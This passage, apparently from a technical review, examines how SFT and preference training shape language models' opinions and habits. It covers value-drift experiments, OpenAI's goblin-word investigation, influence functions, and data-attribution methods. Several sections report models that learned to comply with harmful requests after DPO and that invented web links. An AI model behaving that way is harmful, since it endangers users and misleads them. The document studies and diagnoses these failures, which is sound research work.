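Bhatia and colleagues applied this kind of design to opinions. They fine-tuned four base models (Llama 3 with 3 and 8 billion parameters, and Qwen 3 with 4 and 8 billion) on either WildChat or Alpaca. They then trained the resulting models on a public preference dataset, either UltraFeedback or HH-RLHF, using PPO, DPO or SimPO. SimPO resembles DPO but has no reference model. It trains the model to give the preferred response a higher average log-probability per token than the other response, with a fixed target margin between them.

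The team adapted the 550 test questions, on 11 topics, from prompts written by people in 75 countries. GPT-4o labelled the stance of each response. Two of the researchers checked 100 of these labels and agreed with 92%. Gemini 2.5 Pro also labelled 25,000 of the responses and matched GPT-4o on 93% of them.

The SFT data strongly affected the model's stance. On immigration, the 3-billion-parameter Llama model became more neutral by 0.38 when trained on WildChat but by only 0.01 when trained on Alpaca, which instead raised its support by 0.15. These shifts match the stances in the datasets. Among examples on the tested topics, 72.3% of those in WildChat were neutral and 67% of those in Alpaca were supportive.

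WildChat is also more than five times as large as Alpaca, and both runs went through their data three times, so the amount of training differed as well as the content. That difference can't explain much of the contrast, because the shift towards neutrality was essentially complete after roughly 500 steps of the WildChat run (9%), while the whole Alpaca run took about 1,100. The team saved WildChat checkpoints only every 500 steps, so the shift may have been even faster.

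### How small the preference effect was

Bhatia and colleagues conclude that preference training on the standard datasets causes "minimal to no value drift". Their own figures for UltraFeedback don't support that description. They show the following changes in the probability of a neutral response:

| Topic | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | −0.05 | −0.13 | −0.10 |
| Immigration | −0.10 | −0.12 | −0.17 |
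| Climate change action | −0.18 | −0.10 | −0.24 |

All nine changes are negative. The largest change of any kind was in support for climate action, which rose by 0.27 under SimPO. This made the model 27 percentage points more likely to take a side on climate policy, which a developer would not consider a minimal change. If these figures are for the Llama model trained on WildChat, as the surrounding discussion implies, preference training undid between a quarter and almost half of the neutrality on immigration that the model had learned from SFT.

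The smaller numbers may be noise. If the change varied from question to question with a standard deviation of 0.4, the 95% interval for an average over 50 questions would be about ±0.11. The nine changes also come from the same questions and apparently the same SFT model, so they aren't independent. The study reports no repeated training runs, so it's unknown how much the results would differ with another seed. The evidence still supports a weaker conclusion than the paper's, which is that SFT produced the largest shift and preference training produced smaller ones that were sometimes substantial.

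### Preferred and rejected responses with the same values

Bhatia and colleagues attribute the smaller shifts to the preference data. They estimated the stance of the preferred and the rejected response in each pair and found that, in most pairs, the two took nearly the same stance and differed mainly in length, tone and style. This fits the covariance formula, because when both responses take the same position, the label contains no information about which position is better.

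Neutrality fell every time, which is odd if values barely differed. One explanation is that much of that neutrality wasn't really a value. Of 500 neutral examples the team examined from WildChat, 62% were refusals or close to it, and 38% discussed both sides. Preference data that favours a helpful answer over a refusal would make a model less neutral without favouring any opinion. Nobody has tested this on these models, but one could by counting refusals separately before and after preference training.

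To find out what happens when the values do differ, the team built a new dataset. They took 9,453 prompts from UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF that touched on the 11 topics, and had Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct write one response in favour of a position and one against it. In one set of runs the supportive response counted as preferred, and in the other the opposing one did. The prompts and the responses were the same in both. For the 3-billion-parameter Llama model trained on WildChat, the probability of the favoured stance changed as follows:

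| Method | Immigration, support favoured | Immigration, opposition favoured | Abortion, support favoured | Abortion, opposition favoured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.00 | +0.08 | −0.01 | +0.01 |
| DPO | +0.53 | +0.46 | +0.84 | +0.90 |
| SimPO | +0.15 | +0.02 | +0.43 | 0.00 |

Preference training can therefore change a model's opinions a great deal, at least with DPO. So the modest shifts on UltraFeedback reflect that dataset at least as much as they reflect preference training.

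According to the paper, DPO strengthens stances the SFT model already takes but only partly instils ones it rarely takes. The abortion results are a counterexample, because the SFT model almost never opposed abortion, yet DPO made it do so nearly all the time.

The comparison between algorithms is less reliable, because the team trained with DPO at a learning rate 20 times higher than the one for PPO and SimPO. The learning rate sets how far each step moves the weights, so DPO's larger effect may partly reflect bigger steps. Using the same rate for all three wouldn't be fair either, because their losses differ in scale. A fair test would try several rates for each method and compare models that fit the preferences equally well.

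The finding that PPO preserves the SFT model's values also depends on the starting point. When training began from the Alpaca models and the labels favoured opposition, PPO raised the opposing stance by up to 0.54, and by more than DPO did on 8 of the 11 topics. These figures need confirming, because the paper prints identical magnitudes for Llama 3 3B and Qwen 3 4B, and at least one set is almost certainly a mistake.

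### Values inherited from an earlier model

The responses in WildChat came from GPT-3.5, which favoured neutral and refusal-like answers on sensitive topics. As with Vicuna, SFT on these responses may have copied an effect that RLHF first produced in another model, so the Llama result can't show where assistants' neutrality originally came from.

The Alpaca responses also came from an RLHF model, text-davinci-003, but they made the Llama model more supportive rather than more neutral, so an RLHF-trained teacher doesn't fully explain the results either. The two datasets differ in their prompts as well as their teachers. Alpaca consists mostly of tasks, while WildChat records what people asked a chatbot, including political questions that the chatbot declined to answer. To separate these influences, one could have two new teachers, taken from just before and just after an RLHF stage, answer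 the same WildChat prompts, then fine-tune a copy of the base model on each set of answers.

### Eleven mixtures of opinion

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, controlled the opinions in the training data more precisely. They used multiple-choice questions from American opinion surveys on which the majorities of two groups gave different answers. One pair was Democrats and Republicans, and the others differed in education or religion. They trained on half of the questions, each in 25 reworded versions, and used the other half only for testing.

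The researchers built eleven versions of the training data with the same prompts and the same number of examples. The share of examples in which Group 1's answer was the correct one rose from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points. They trained three base models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and OLMo 2 7B) in five ways: SFT alone, or SFT followed by DPO, by GRPO, or by both in either order. In the main experiment, the earlier stages used balanced data, and only the last stage used the mixture under test.

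In the GRPO stage, the researchers drew one of the two groups' answers at random for each prompt, in proportion to the mixture, and rewarded the model for matching it. This stage was not RLHF, and it used no reward model or KL penalty. The study can therefore show how reinforcement learning responds to a mixture of opinions, but not how a reward model would represent that mixture.

They measured agreement as

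$$\text{Agr}=\frac{n_1}{n_1+n_2},$$

where $n_1$ and $n_2$ count the questions on which the model chose group 1's and group 2's majority answer. A model amplifies an imbalance if its agreement is further from 50% than the mixture was. For example, after SFT on data with 60% Democratic answers, Llama agreed with Democrats on 72% of the training questions. After DPO on the same mixture, it agreed on 75%.

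On the training questions, the models amplified the lean in the data in 44 of the 45 combinations of model, path and pair of groups. This amplification remained with two additional seeds. On the questions kept for testing, the models leaned in the same direction as the data, but usually by less.

### Problems with measuring amplification

Part of this amplification comes from the measurement, because the researchers recorded only each model's most probable answer. If a model learned the 60% mixture perfectly and gave the Democratic answer a probability of 60% on every question, that answer would always be the most probable, and the model's measured agreement would be 100%. The SFT models seem to have learned the mixture in roughly this way, because they divided their probability fairly evenly when the data was balanced.

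Liu and colleagues repeated the analysis with a score that uses all the probabilities. Amplification was smaller but still present, and it fell most for SFT. This second score can also mislead, because it measures whether a model's probabilities are closer to one group's survey answers or the other's, and the two groups answered many questions in similar proportions. Suppose 60% of Democrats and 40% of Republicans chose the first of two options, and the training data also gave that option 60%. A model that copied the data exactly would match the Democrats perfectly, score 100% and count as amplifying the imbalance.

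Neither score can therefore show that training exaggerates the opinions in its data, but a user who receives only the most probable answer will still see an exaggerated version of those opinions. Comparisons between paths are also informative, since the same scores apply to all of them.

### The order of training stages

The next table gives the published amplification scores in percentage points, averaged over the three models and three pairs of groups. The last column comes from a second experiment, in which the researchers trained eleven versions of each model to express different political preferences, then tried to make them balanced again by varying the final mixture.

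| Path | Amplification, training questions | Amplification, test questions | Starting models, out of 33, that no mixture rebalanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT (repeated in the second experiment) | 15.4 | −5.0 | 0 |
| SFT, DPO | 16.5 | −6.6 | At most 6 |
| SFT, GRPO | 8.9 | −7.7 | At most 6 |
| SFT, DPO, GRPO | 4.4 | −10.3 | 17 |
| SFT, GRPO, DPO | 12.9 | −8.8 | 10 |

The order of the training stages clearly matters. Average amplification was 4.4 points when GRPO followed DPO, against 12.9 when DPO came last. The low figure isn't evidence that the path ending in GRPO is the fairest. A policy that maximised this reward would always give the majority answer, because that answer matches the randomly drawn target most often. Ideal training would therefore amplify completely, and low amplification means that the GRPO stage fell well short of it.

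Liu and colleagues suggest this happened because DPO had made the models very confident in their answers, leaving GRPO few differences to learn from. In these runs GRPO compared eight answers to each prompt, and the model learns nothing from a prompt if all eight are the same. A model that gives one answer 95% of the time will produce eight identical answers about 66% of the time. The second experiment supports this explanation, since the same path was the worst at removing an existing preference. It amplified the new data least and retained the most influence from the old data.

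SFT overrode earlier preferences most easily in this study, but that may simply be because its learning rate was 40 times the rate for DPO and GRPO. Similarly, in Value Drifts, DPO changed the WildChat models most when the preference data contained strong opinions, and it also had the higher learning rate in that comparison. Neither study shows how much of the difference would remain if every method had a well-chosen learning rate.

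### Whether earlier training persists

Two models can give the same answers and still react differently to further changes. Liu and colleagues compared Llama checkpoints with different training histories, counting how often an intervention switched an answer to the opposing group's. One intervention halved the weight changes from the last training stage. This switched 59% of answers in models that had first learned to favour Republicans and then Democrats, but at most 1% in models that had favoured the same party after both of their training stages. Some of this switching is to be expected, because the intervention removed half of the weight changes that had caused the reversal, but it does show that the earlier preference was still present and could return.

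A model's earlier training also affected how it responded to prompts. The researchers told models to ignore the question and choose the opposing party's answer. In models that favoured Democrats after two stages of training, this instruction switched 39% of answers if the first stage had left the model neutral, but only 14% if the first stage had already made it favour Democrats. Testing the finished models' opinions would not have revealed this difference.

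Persistence matters to developers because they often train a model to be safe and then train it further to be helpful. The opinion experiments suggest that whether the safety training lasts will depend on the training method, its settings and whether the later data is relevant to what the model learned earlier. But we can't use them to predict how often a model will refuse a dangerous request, because choosing between two survey answers is a much simpler behaviour. Glass and colleagues' results on edited refusals don't resolve this either, because their SFT and RLHF runs used different data and settings.

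To test properly whether safety training persists, researchers would train four models from the same checkpoint: one for safety only, one for helpfulness only, and two for both, in opposite orders. They should test each model on both harmful and ordinary requests. A model could appear to keep its safety training just because the helpfulness training was too weak to change anything, and only its score on ordinary requests would show this.

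### Values that pass through unrelated data

The same study gives a reason to be careful with any SFT control whose examples come from another model. Liu and colleagues chose pairs of Llama teachers, one leaning towards each group, and had them answer 5,000 questions from each of three benchmarks that don't ask for opinions: WinoGrande (which word a blank refers to), MMLU (general knowledge) and GSM8K (school mathematics). They then fine-tuned smaller Llama, Qwen and OLMo models on the answers.

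The students nevertheless picked up their teachers' leanings. The researchers subtracted the agreement score of the student trained by one teacher from that of the student trained by the other, which cancels out the opinions both started with. On average, this gap had the same sign as the gap between the teachers for every benchmark, student model and training path. It also appeared on survey questions the teachers had never been trained on. The answers to GSM8K were worked solutions rather than numbered options, so a habit of choosing a certain option number can't be the whole explanation.

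If this holds for ordinary assistants, removing opinionated examples from a dataset won't make it a neutral baseline as long as an RLHF-trained model wrote the rest. A cleaner control would use examples written by people, or by a model from before preference training.

### Pretraining from scratch

All these experiments start from base models whose pretraining data somebody else chose. For *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025) chose the data themselves. They pretrained models with 150 million and 1 billion parameters on public mathematical text, mixed with up to three sets of solved problems in recognisable formats. TinyGSM and OpenMathInstruct1 contain solutions written as code, and OpenMathInstruct2 contains solutions in ordinary language. The team then trained the models on school mathematics problems using PPO and other methods, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and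 0 otherwise, and counted how often each format appeared in the models' answers.

In the smaller models, PPO usually settled on a single format within one pass over the problems, and accuracy rose most as it did so. Neither the most common format nor the most accurate one always won. One model initially wrote 62% of its solutions in the OpenMathInstruct1 format and 28% in the TinyGSM format, and PPO made it switch almost entirely to TinyGSM. The researchers then pretrained another model with twice as much OpenMathInstruct1 data. It began with a similar split and its TinyGSM solutions were more accurate, but PPO moved it to OpenMathInstruct1, and it ended up less accurate than the first model.

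The ideal solution also makes the wrong prediction here. Two correct answers to the same problem earn the same reward whatever their format, so ideal training would leave the ratio of their probabilities unchanged. One format could then take over completely only if the others almost never produced a correct answer. More probably, the model learned from each success to use that format on other problems too, and the ideal solution doesn't account for this influence between prompts. Increasing the KL penalty tenfold preserved some of the answers in ordinary language, with about the same accuracy.

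PPO even strengthened minor stylistic habits. Zhao and colleagues pretrained one model on TinyGSM alone, whose solutions begin with a comment that repeats the question. During PPO, the model repeated the question more consistently and settled on one kind of quotation mark for the comment, although neither habit affected whether the answer was correct. A researcher who saw only the finished model might think that this punctuation earned a higher reward.

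These experiments rewarded correct answers and used no human preferences. RLHF could have different effects, since a reward model can score format as well as content. But the experiments show that reinforcement learning can make a habit from pretraining nearly universal without rewarding it. When RLHF makes a model's style more uniform, it is therefore worth checking whether the reward model scores that style higher before attributing the change to the raters.

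### From small models to frontier models

These designs need so many training runs that researchers use small models. To study the stability of political opinions, Liu and colleagues trained 297 checkpoints of each model, updating only a small set of added weights to save compute. No developer is likely to train that many checkpoints of a frontier model.

Small-scale retraining is good for showing that a cause is sufficient. Bhatia and colleagues moved a model's stance on abortion in opposite directions by reversing the preference labels, so preference data can change a language model's stance. The effect might be weaker or stronger in a larger model, but there is no obvious reason why size alone would make the labels irrelevant. Negative results transfer less well. PPO failed to change one small model's opinions at one learning rate, but this is weak evidence about what happens when a company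 tunes its reinforcement learning carefully and runs it for much longer.

The size and direction of an effect can both change with model scale. Zhao and colleagues pretrained a smaller and a larger model on the same mixture, and PPO shifted the smaller one's outputs to code and the larger one's to ordinary language. Even models of similar size can respond differently to the same training. When Liu and colleagues applied GRPO and then DPO, they could rebalance all eleven versions of OLMo 2 but only four of the eleven versions of Qwen3.

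The best use of small models is to find which factors deserve a full-scale test. An effect that keeps its direction in several model families, and across a tenfold range of sizes, is a reasonable candidate. The developer can then train one pair of larger models that differ only in that factor. The Gemini comparison, which used far larger models, matched the Value Drifts finding that much of a model's character is in place after SFT, but it can't confirm that the preference data is the reason. To confirm that, a frontier laboratory would have to run the same preference stage twice from the same SFT checkpoint, once with the usual pairs and once with pairs that clearly differ in values.

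## Tracing a behaviour to rewards and preference examples

Developers can retrain a model to test a suspected cause of a behaviour. But when they notice an odd habit in a finished model, they often have no particular cause in mind and have to search the rewards and training examples for one.

### The goblin investigation

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes one such search. After GPT-5.1 came out in November 2025, users complained that ChatGPT had become overfamiliar, so the company checked ChatGPT's answers for verbal tics. "Goblin" had become 175% more common and "gremlin" 52% more common. These increases did not look alarming until GPT-5.4, when staff and users noticed a bigger rise.

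"Nerdy", one of ChatGPT's optional personalities, accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of "goblin" mentions, or about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT. The personality's system prompt asked for playful language, which could explain part of the gap. But the habit also seemed to grow from one model to the next, which suggested that training contributed.

The team then used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to compare reinforcement learning outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that did not. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style scored the creature outputs higher in 76.2% of the datasets. This comparison is close to the covariance calculation, with g = 1 for a response that mentions a creature. Even if the reward favoured playful answers and not the word itself, training would still have made goblins more common if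 playful answers mentioned them more often. The 76.2% figure does not measure how much higher the scores were, so it cannot be used to calculate the size of the effect.

The reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but goblins also appeared in responses without it. OpenAI tracked both conditions during training and found that mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in each. The ideal solution would not lead to this, but learning shared across prompts could. If training adds the same amount to the log-odds of a rare word in both conditions, the word's frequency grows by about the same factor in each.

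GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality, but it mentioned goblins even more than GPT-5.4 did. Its SFT data contained many examples with "goblin" and "gremlin". The team also identified "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" as overused words, but found that most uses of "frog" were legitimate. OpenAI attributes this to a loop in which reinforcement learning makes a tic more common, the model's outputs go into later SFT data, and SFT strengthens the tic.

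The word counts, the reward comparison and the parallel rise are measurements. The causal links between them are inferences, and each has at least one rival:

| Inferred link | Evidence | Another possible explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The Nerdy reward caused the rise under the Nerdy prompt | The reward usually favoured creature words, and mentions rose during training | Other rewards also favoured them |
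| The habit spread from Nerdy training to other conversations | Mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without the prompt | A common cause acted on both conditions |
| SFT on model outputs strengthened the habit | GPT-5.5's SFT data contained many creature words | The Nerdy reward was still in use when GPT-5.5's training began |

OpenAI's explanation is more plausible than these alternatives because one reward accounts for all the observations. But OpenAI doesn't report a retraining run that changes only that reward. It retired the personality in March 2026, then removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data, so a later fall in mentions of goblins could be due to either the reward's removal or the filter. Separating their effects would take four training runs from the same checkpoint, one for each combination of reward (on or off) and filter (on or off).

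The case may also not be RLHF in the narrow sense, because OpenAI does not say whether the Nerdy reward was based on human comparisons, a written rubric or something else.

### The influence of one example

Counting creature words was enough to find suspicious SFT examples, because the habit consisted of using particular words. Agreement with false claims can't be identified by particular words, so researchers need to define how much a single training example influences the behaviour.

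The usual definition imagines removing the example and training again. Let θ* be the weights after training on all n examples, and $\theta^*_{-z}$ the weights after training without example z. Let φ be a smooth measure of the behaviour, such as the log-probability of a response that endorses a false claim. The influence of z, in the leave-one-out form that *Under the Influence* (2026) gives, is

$$\mathcal I(z)=\phi(\theta^*_{-z})-\phi(\theta^*).$$

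A negative value means that the behaviour becomes weaker without the example, so the example was promoting it.

Nobody can compute this directly for a large dataset. OLMo 2's DPO stage used 378,341 preference pairs, so the calculation would take that many further training runs, one for each pair. A single pair also changes the model so little that variation between random seeds would hide its effect.

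Influence functions replace the retraining with calculus. Instead of deleting z, one adds a small extra weight ε to its loss:

$$\theta(\epsilon)=\arg\min_\theta\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n L(\theta,z_i)+\epsilon\,L(\theta,z).$$

Setting ε = −1/n removes the example. At a minimum the gradient is zero, and differentiating that condition with respect to ε shows how the weights begin to move:

$$\frac{d\theta}{d\epsilon}\bigg|_{\epsilon=0}=-H^{-1}\,\nabla L(\theta^*,z).$$

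Here H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss, which describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. Multiplying by the gradient of φ and by −1/n gives

$$\mathcal I(z)\approx\frac1n\,\nabla\phi(\theta^*)^{\top}H^{-1}\,\nabla L(\theta^*,z).$$

Suppose a model has one parameter, θ, which estimates how often raters prefer agreement. Fitting it to 100 ratings, 30 of which favour agreement, by minimising half the squared error gives θ* = 0.30. Removing one of those 30 ratings changes the estimate to 29/99, a fall of 0.0071. Here H = 1 and the gradient is 0.30 − 1, so the formula predicts a fall of 0.0070.

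The approximation also works on somewhat larger problems of this kind. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (2017), which brought the idea to modern machine learning, found that it closely matched actual retraining for a simple classifier of handwritten digits. Such a classifier has a single best solution, whereas a neural network has many and training usually stops before reaching any of them. *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (2022) tested the predictions on several tasks and found that they did not match retraining for neural networks. They did match a different quantity, roughly how the finished model would respond to a change in the example's weight if a penalty kept the model's predictions and parameters close to their current values. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) therefore interprets its influence scores for a language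 model as sensitivity to giving a sentence more weight, rather than as a forecast of training without it.

The Hessian causes a practical problem too. For a model with 7 billion parameters it has about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries, far too many to store. One approach, which *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) applied to language models, uses a structured approximation called EK-FAC. A cheaper approach drops the Hessian. One small training step on z at learning rate η changes φ by about

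$$-\eta\,\nabla\phi(\theta)^{\top}\nabla L(\theta,z),$$

so a researcher can compare the two gradients at several checkpoints and average the results. A method called LESS does this with compressed gradients.

These formulas suit SFT and DPO, whose losses are sums over a fixed set of examples. For RLHF, an influence calculation would have to trace the effect of each comparison through two rounds of training, first of the reward model and then of the policy. This is one reason much of the work on preference data uses DPO.

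### Tracing a regression in OLMo 2

*Probe-Based Data Attribution* (Xiao and Aranguri, 2026) ranks preference pairs without using gradients. Its test case is a safety regression in OLMo 2 7B. The SFT checkpoint refuses certain harmful requests whether or not they come with a harmless formatting instruction, such as a word limit. The DPO checkpoint still refuses the plain requests but sometimes complies when the formatting instruction is added. Nobody deliberately put this behaviour into the data. The evaluation used 120 prompts from real users, with 100 responses to each, and a language model as judge. A model from a rerun of the original DPO stage gave harmful responses 7.63% of the time, while the SFT model almost never did.

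The method represents both the behaviour and the training pairs as changes in the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes as it reads text. It has four steps.

1. Find prompts that show the behaviour. A language model wrote 8,000 harmful requests, and Xiao and Aranguri kept the 150 for which only the DPO model, and only with a format instruction, gave a harmful response.
2. Compute a vector for the behaviour. For each prompt p, they fed the DPO model's harmful response $r_1$ and the SFT model's harmless response $r_0$ through the SFT checkpoint. They averaged the activations at layer 20 over each response, written $\bar a$ below, and took the difference. The mean of the 150 differences is the probe vector.
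3. Compute a vector for each training pair d in the same way, from its accepted and rejected responses.
4. Rank the pairs by how closely their vectors point in the direction of the probe.

In symbols, the vectors and the score are

$$v=\bar a(p,r_1)-\bar a(p,r_0),\qquad v_d=\bar a(p_d,r_d^+)-\bar a(p_d,r_d^-),\qquad \text{score}(d)=\frac{v\cdot v_d}{\|v\|\,\|v_d\|},$$

with v averaged over the 150 prompts before scoring. The score is the cosine similarity, which runs from −1 for opposite directions to 1 for the same direction. It ignores the length of the vectors, so a pair whose responses differ slightly in the right direction can outrank one whose responses differ a great deal in another.

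To check the probe vector, they added twice its value to the SFT model's activations. Harmful responses rose from 0% to 29% when a format instruction was present and hardly changed without one. The vector captured something close to the regression rather than a general willingness to cause harm.

In most of the highest-scoring pairs, one response refused the request and the other fulfilled it, and the one that fulfilled it was marked as better. The lowest-scoring pairs showed the reverse, so the dataset rewarded both complying and refusing. The way the dataset was built helps explain this. Models from a pool of 20 answered each prompt, GPT-4o graded the answers without any human raters, and the best-graded answer became the accepted one. A grader that gives credit for following instructions can mark a refusal down.

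### Retraining without the suspects

A ranking is only a hypothesis about which preference pairs cause the behaviour. To test it, Xiao and Aranguri either removed the top-ranked pairs or swapped their accepted and rejected labels, then repeated DPO from the SFT checkpoint. They compared the probe with LESS, with a language model that scored each response for toxicity, and with random selection. The table gives the rate of harmful responses, which was 7.63% with the original data.

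| Ranking method | Remove 3,000 | Remove 12,000 | Remove 30,000 | Swap 3,000 | Swap 12,000 | Swap 30,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 6.78% | 8.18% | 6.67% | 7.68% | 5.16% | 4.96% |
| LESS | 3.75% | 3.10% | 5.78% | 6.71% | 2.57% | 2.51% |
| Toxicity judge | 3.48% | 3.90% | 3.61% | 6.89% | 4.63% | 3.73% |
| Probe | 5.13% | 3.30% | 2.86% | 6.38% | 6.33% | 1.66% |

Removing the probe's top 30,000 pairs, about 8% of the data, cut the behaviour by 63%, and swapping their labels cut it by 78%. Swapping the labels of 30,000 random pairs cut it by 35%, perhaps by weakening the preference signal as a whole. The behaviour was therefore about two-thirds lower after swapping the probe's pairs than after swapping random ones.

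The evidence that the probe ranks better than LESS and the judge is weaker. Both did better when the team removed only 3,000 pairs. The published intervals cover variation between prompts, not between training runs, and the three random removals range from 6.67% to 8.18%. Many of the differences between the three methods are smaller than that 1.51-point range. Removing more pairs with LESS made the result worse. Xiao and Aranguri attribute this to noisy gradients for examples unlike the test cases, but they did not test that explanation.

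Scoring the full dataset with the probe took about 12 hours on an H100 graphics processor and cost $30, compared with 128 hours and $320 for LESS and $500 for the judge. These figures exclude the cost of building the probe. Finding the 150 prompts involved generating and judging 3.2 million responses (100 to each of 8,000 requests, with and without the format instruction, from each of two checkpoints). LESS used the same 150 prompts, but the toxicity judge did not use them.

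Removing pairs barely changed scores in mathematics and instruction-following. Swapping the labels on 30,000 pairs lowered the mathematics score from 72.5% to about 68%, whether the pairs were chosen by the probe or at random. Swapping the labels on the probe's pairs also raised the rate of refusals of safe prompts from 6.8% to 11.2%.

Xiao and Aranguri then asked which of the 20 source models had written the suspicious answers. They used a variant of the probe that compares each pair with all 150 behaviour vectors and keeps the highest similarity. Dropping every pair that involved the four most over-represented models cut the behaviour to 1.17%, a fall of about 85%. With the original probe, they dropped a different four and reached 2.33%. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, a web version of the same work, reports that the ranking methods gave different sets of four and that dropping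 any of these sets produced a large fall. Dropping four models also removes a lot of data, which would be about 37% of the pairs if all 20 had contributed equally. A run without four randomly chosen models would show how much of the fall depends on choosing the right ones.

### Describing what preference data reward

The probe works only for a behaviour that is already known. Other methods start from the dataset and look for differences between the preferred and rejected responses.

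In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) use a sparse autoencoder to identify what raters prefer. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that re-expresses a long list of numbers as many features, only a few of which are active at once. People can often recognise what a feature stands for, such as a response's use of headings. The procedure, set out in an earlier version titled *Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences*, turns each response into a list of numbers called an embedding, converts the embedding into features, and selects the features that predict which response raters chose. In six widely used RLHF datasets, five to ten features accounted for much of the preference signal.

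Movva and colleagues distinguish the preferences a dataset can measure from the preferences its annotators express. In a dataset like those Bhatia and colleagues examined, the two responses usually take nearly the same stance, so raters' choices can hardly show what they think about immigration, for example. Another dataset might contain many pairs of responses that disagree and show that raters didn't care which stance a response took. Either dataset would have little effect on a model's opinions, but to teach a position, a developer would need new response pairs in the first case and different raters in the second.

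*Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) derives written principles, rather than features, from preference comparisons. It tests the principles by having a language model use them to annotate pairs of responses. Principles are easier than features to read and to check for bias.

Neither kind of description identifies why raters chose as they did. If raters like detailed answers and detailed answers tend to have headings, headings will predict their choices even if no rater cares about headings. A model trained on the data might still learn to use headings.

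### Predicting behaviour from the pairs

In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) go further by testing such descriptions against what a model learns. They pass the preference data through the SFT model and apply a sparse autoencoder to its activations, so the features describe the text as that model represents it. They group features that tend to be active together, then measure how much more often each group appears in accepted responses than in rejected ones. Most of the team works at Goodfire, which is building the technique into a commercial product.

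The calculation is a relative of the covariance formula. For two responses drawn independently from one policy,

$$\text{Cov}(g,r)=\tfrac12\,\mathbb E\Big[\big(g(y_1)-g(y_2)\big)\big(r(y_1)-r(y_2)\big)\Big].$$

A preference label records which of two responses has the higher reward, but not by how much. The average difference in a feature between accepted and rejected responses is therefore a rough substitute for the feature's covariance with the reward. The substitute is also rough because other models generated the responses.

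Chosen responses are often longer, which would make many features look preferred. To correct for this, Bhalla and colleagues sort the pairs into clusters by the concepts their responses contain, regardless of which response won. For each cluster and each group of features, they average the accepted-minus-rejected difference over the pairs in the cluster, then subtract the average over all the other pairs. This largely cancels out any preference that merely reflects longer responses throughout the dataset. They keep a result only if it has the same sign in both halves of the data. A second version of the method sorts pairs by prompt and can find a preference that applies only to, say, questions about physics.

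They tested the predictions by training Llama 3.1 8B on Dolci, the open post-training data for Olmo 3. They trained it first on Dolci's SFT examples and then, using DPO, on its roughly 260,000 preference pairs, and compared the features of its responses before and after DPO. Predicted and observed changes had an R² of 0.9, meaning that a straight line through them accounts for 90% of the variation. The version of the method that sorts by prompt had an R² of 0.58. Both figures are for groups of features, on prompts from Dolci itself, and the same autoencoder was used to predict and measure the changes, so the 0.9 does not mean that the method can predict 90% of the behaviours a user would notice.

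The method flagged Dolci pairs in which the accepted response complies with a harmful request, often because the request is framed as fiction, and the rejected response refuses. It therefore predicted that DPO would make models refuse fewer harmful requests, which happened in models including Olmo 3 7B and Olmo 3.1 32B. DPO also reduced needless refusals, so part of the change may be a general reluctance to refuse. Ai2 (2026), the institute behind Olmo, notes that this tracing depended on access to the individual accepted and rejected responses and the intermediate checkpoints.

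Other forecast changes were harder to anticipate. After DPO, the Llama model gave many more web links in answers on sensitive topics, and almost all the links the team inspected were made up. It also became more willing to write fan fiction in which characters pass gas in a pond and kill the fish. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* cites the fan fiction as a reason to inspect data before training, since nobody would have written a test for it.

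To check the method on a behaviour with a known cause, Bhalla and colleagues trained a model to mention goblins by rewriting the responses to 5% of the SFT prompts and adding goblin-favouring pairs for 5% of the DPO prompts. The trained model then mentioned goblins in about half its responses to unrelated benchmark questions. This supports one part of OpenAI's account, because a small share of the training data was enough to spread the habit far beyond the prompts where it was taught. The experiment did not test whether a reward confined to one system prompt would do the same.

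Prediction was more successful than repair. The team's most reliable remedy for the loss of safety was to subtract a penalty from the reward,

$$r'(x,y)=r(x,y)-\lambda\,s(x,y),$$

where s measures how strongly a response shows the unwanted concept and λ sets the strength. This restored or increased refusals of harmful requests in most of the models and kept much of DPO's gain in accuracy. For four narrower behaviours, including the links and the fan fiction, the best remedy reduced the average rate, but only the reduction in made-up links was statistically significant.

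### What filtering and retraining proves

If removing a set of examples S and retraining reduces a behaviour more than removing an equally large random set, and the difference exceeds the variation between runs, then the examples in S together helped cause the behaviour, given the rest of the data. This is stronger evidence than any similarity score, but it doesn't show that each example mattered or which property of the examples was responsible. In OLMo 2, for instance, the top-ranked pairs were often both requests for fiction with detailed instructions and cases of compliance, so either property could have been responsible. Swapping the labels helps because it keeps the text and reverses only which response is preferred.

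A failed removal is harder to interpret, because examples can substitute for one another. In this invented case, A and B are two sets of examples, and the entries give the rate of some behaviour after training:

| Training data includes | If either set is enough | If both sets are needed |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 30% | 30% |
| A only | 30% | 0% |
| B only | 30% | 0% |
| Neither | 0% | 0% |

If either set is enough to cause the behaviour, removing only A or only B has no effect, although together they are the whole cause. If both are needed, removing either one eliminates the behaviour, so each appears to be responsible for all 30 points. Influence scores have the same weakness. Researchers often add them up over many documents to compare kinds of text, as in the study of social reasoning that Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack* (2026) describes, but the total predicts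 the effect of removing a whole group only if its documents don't interact. Training many models on random subsets of the data would reveal such interactions, but few people can afford to do this for a language model.

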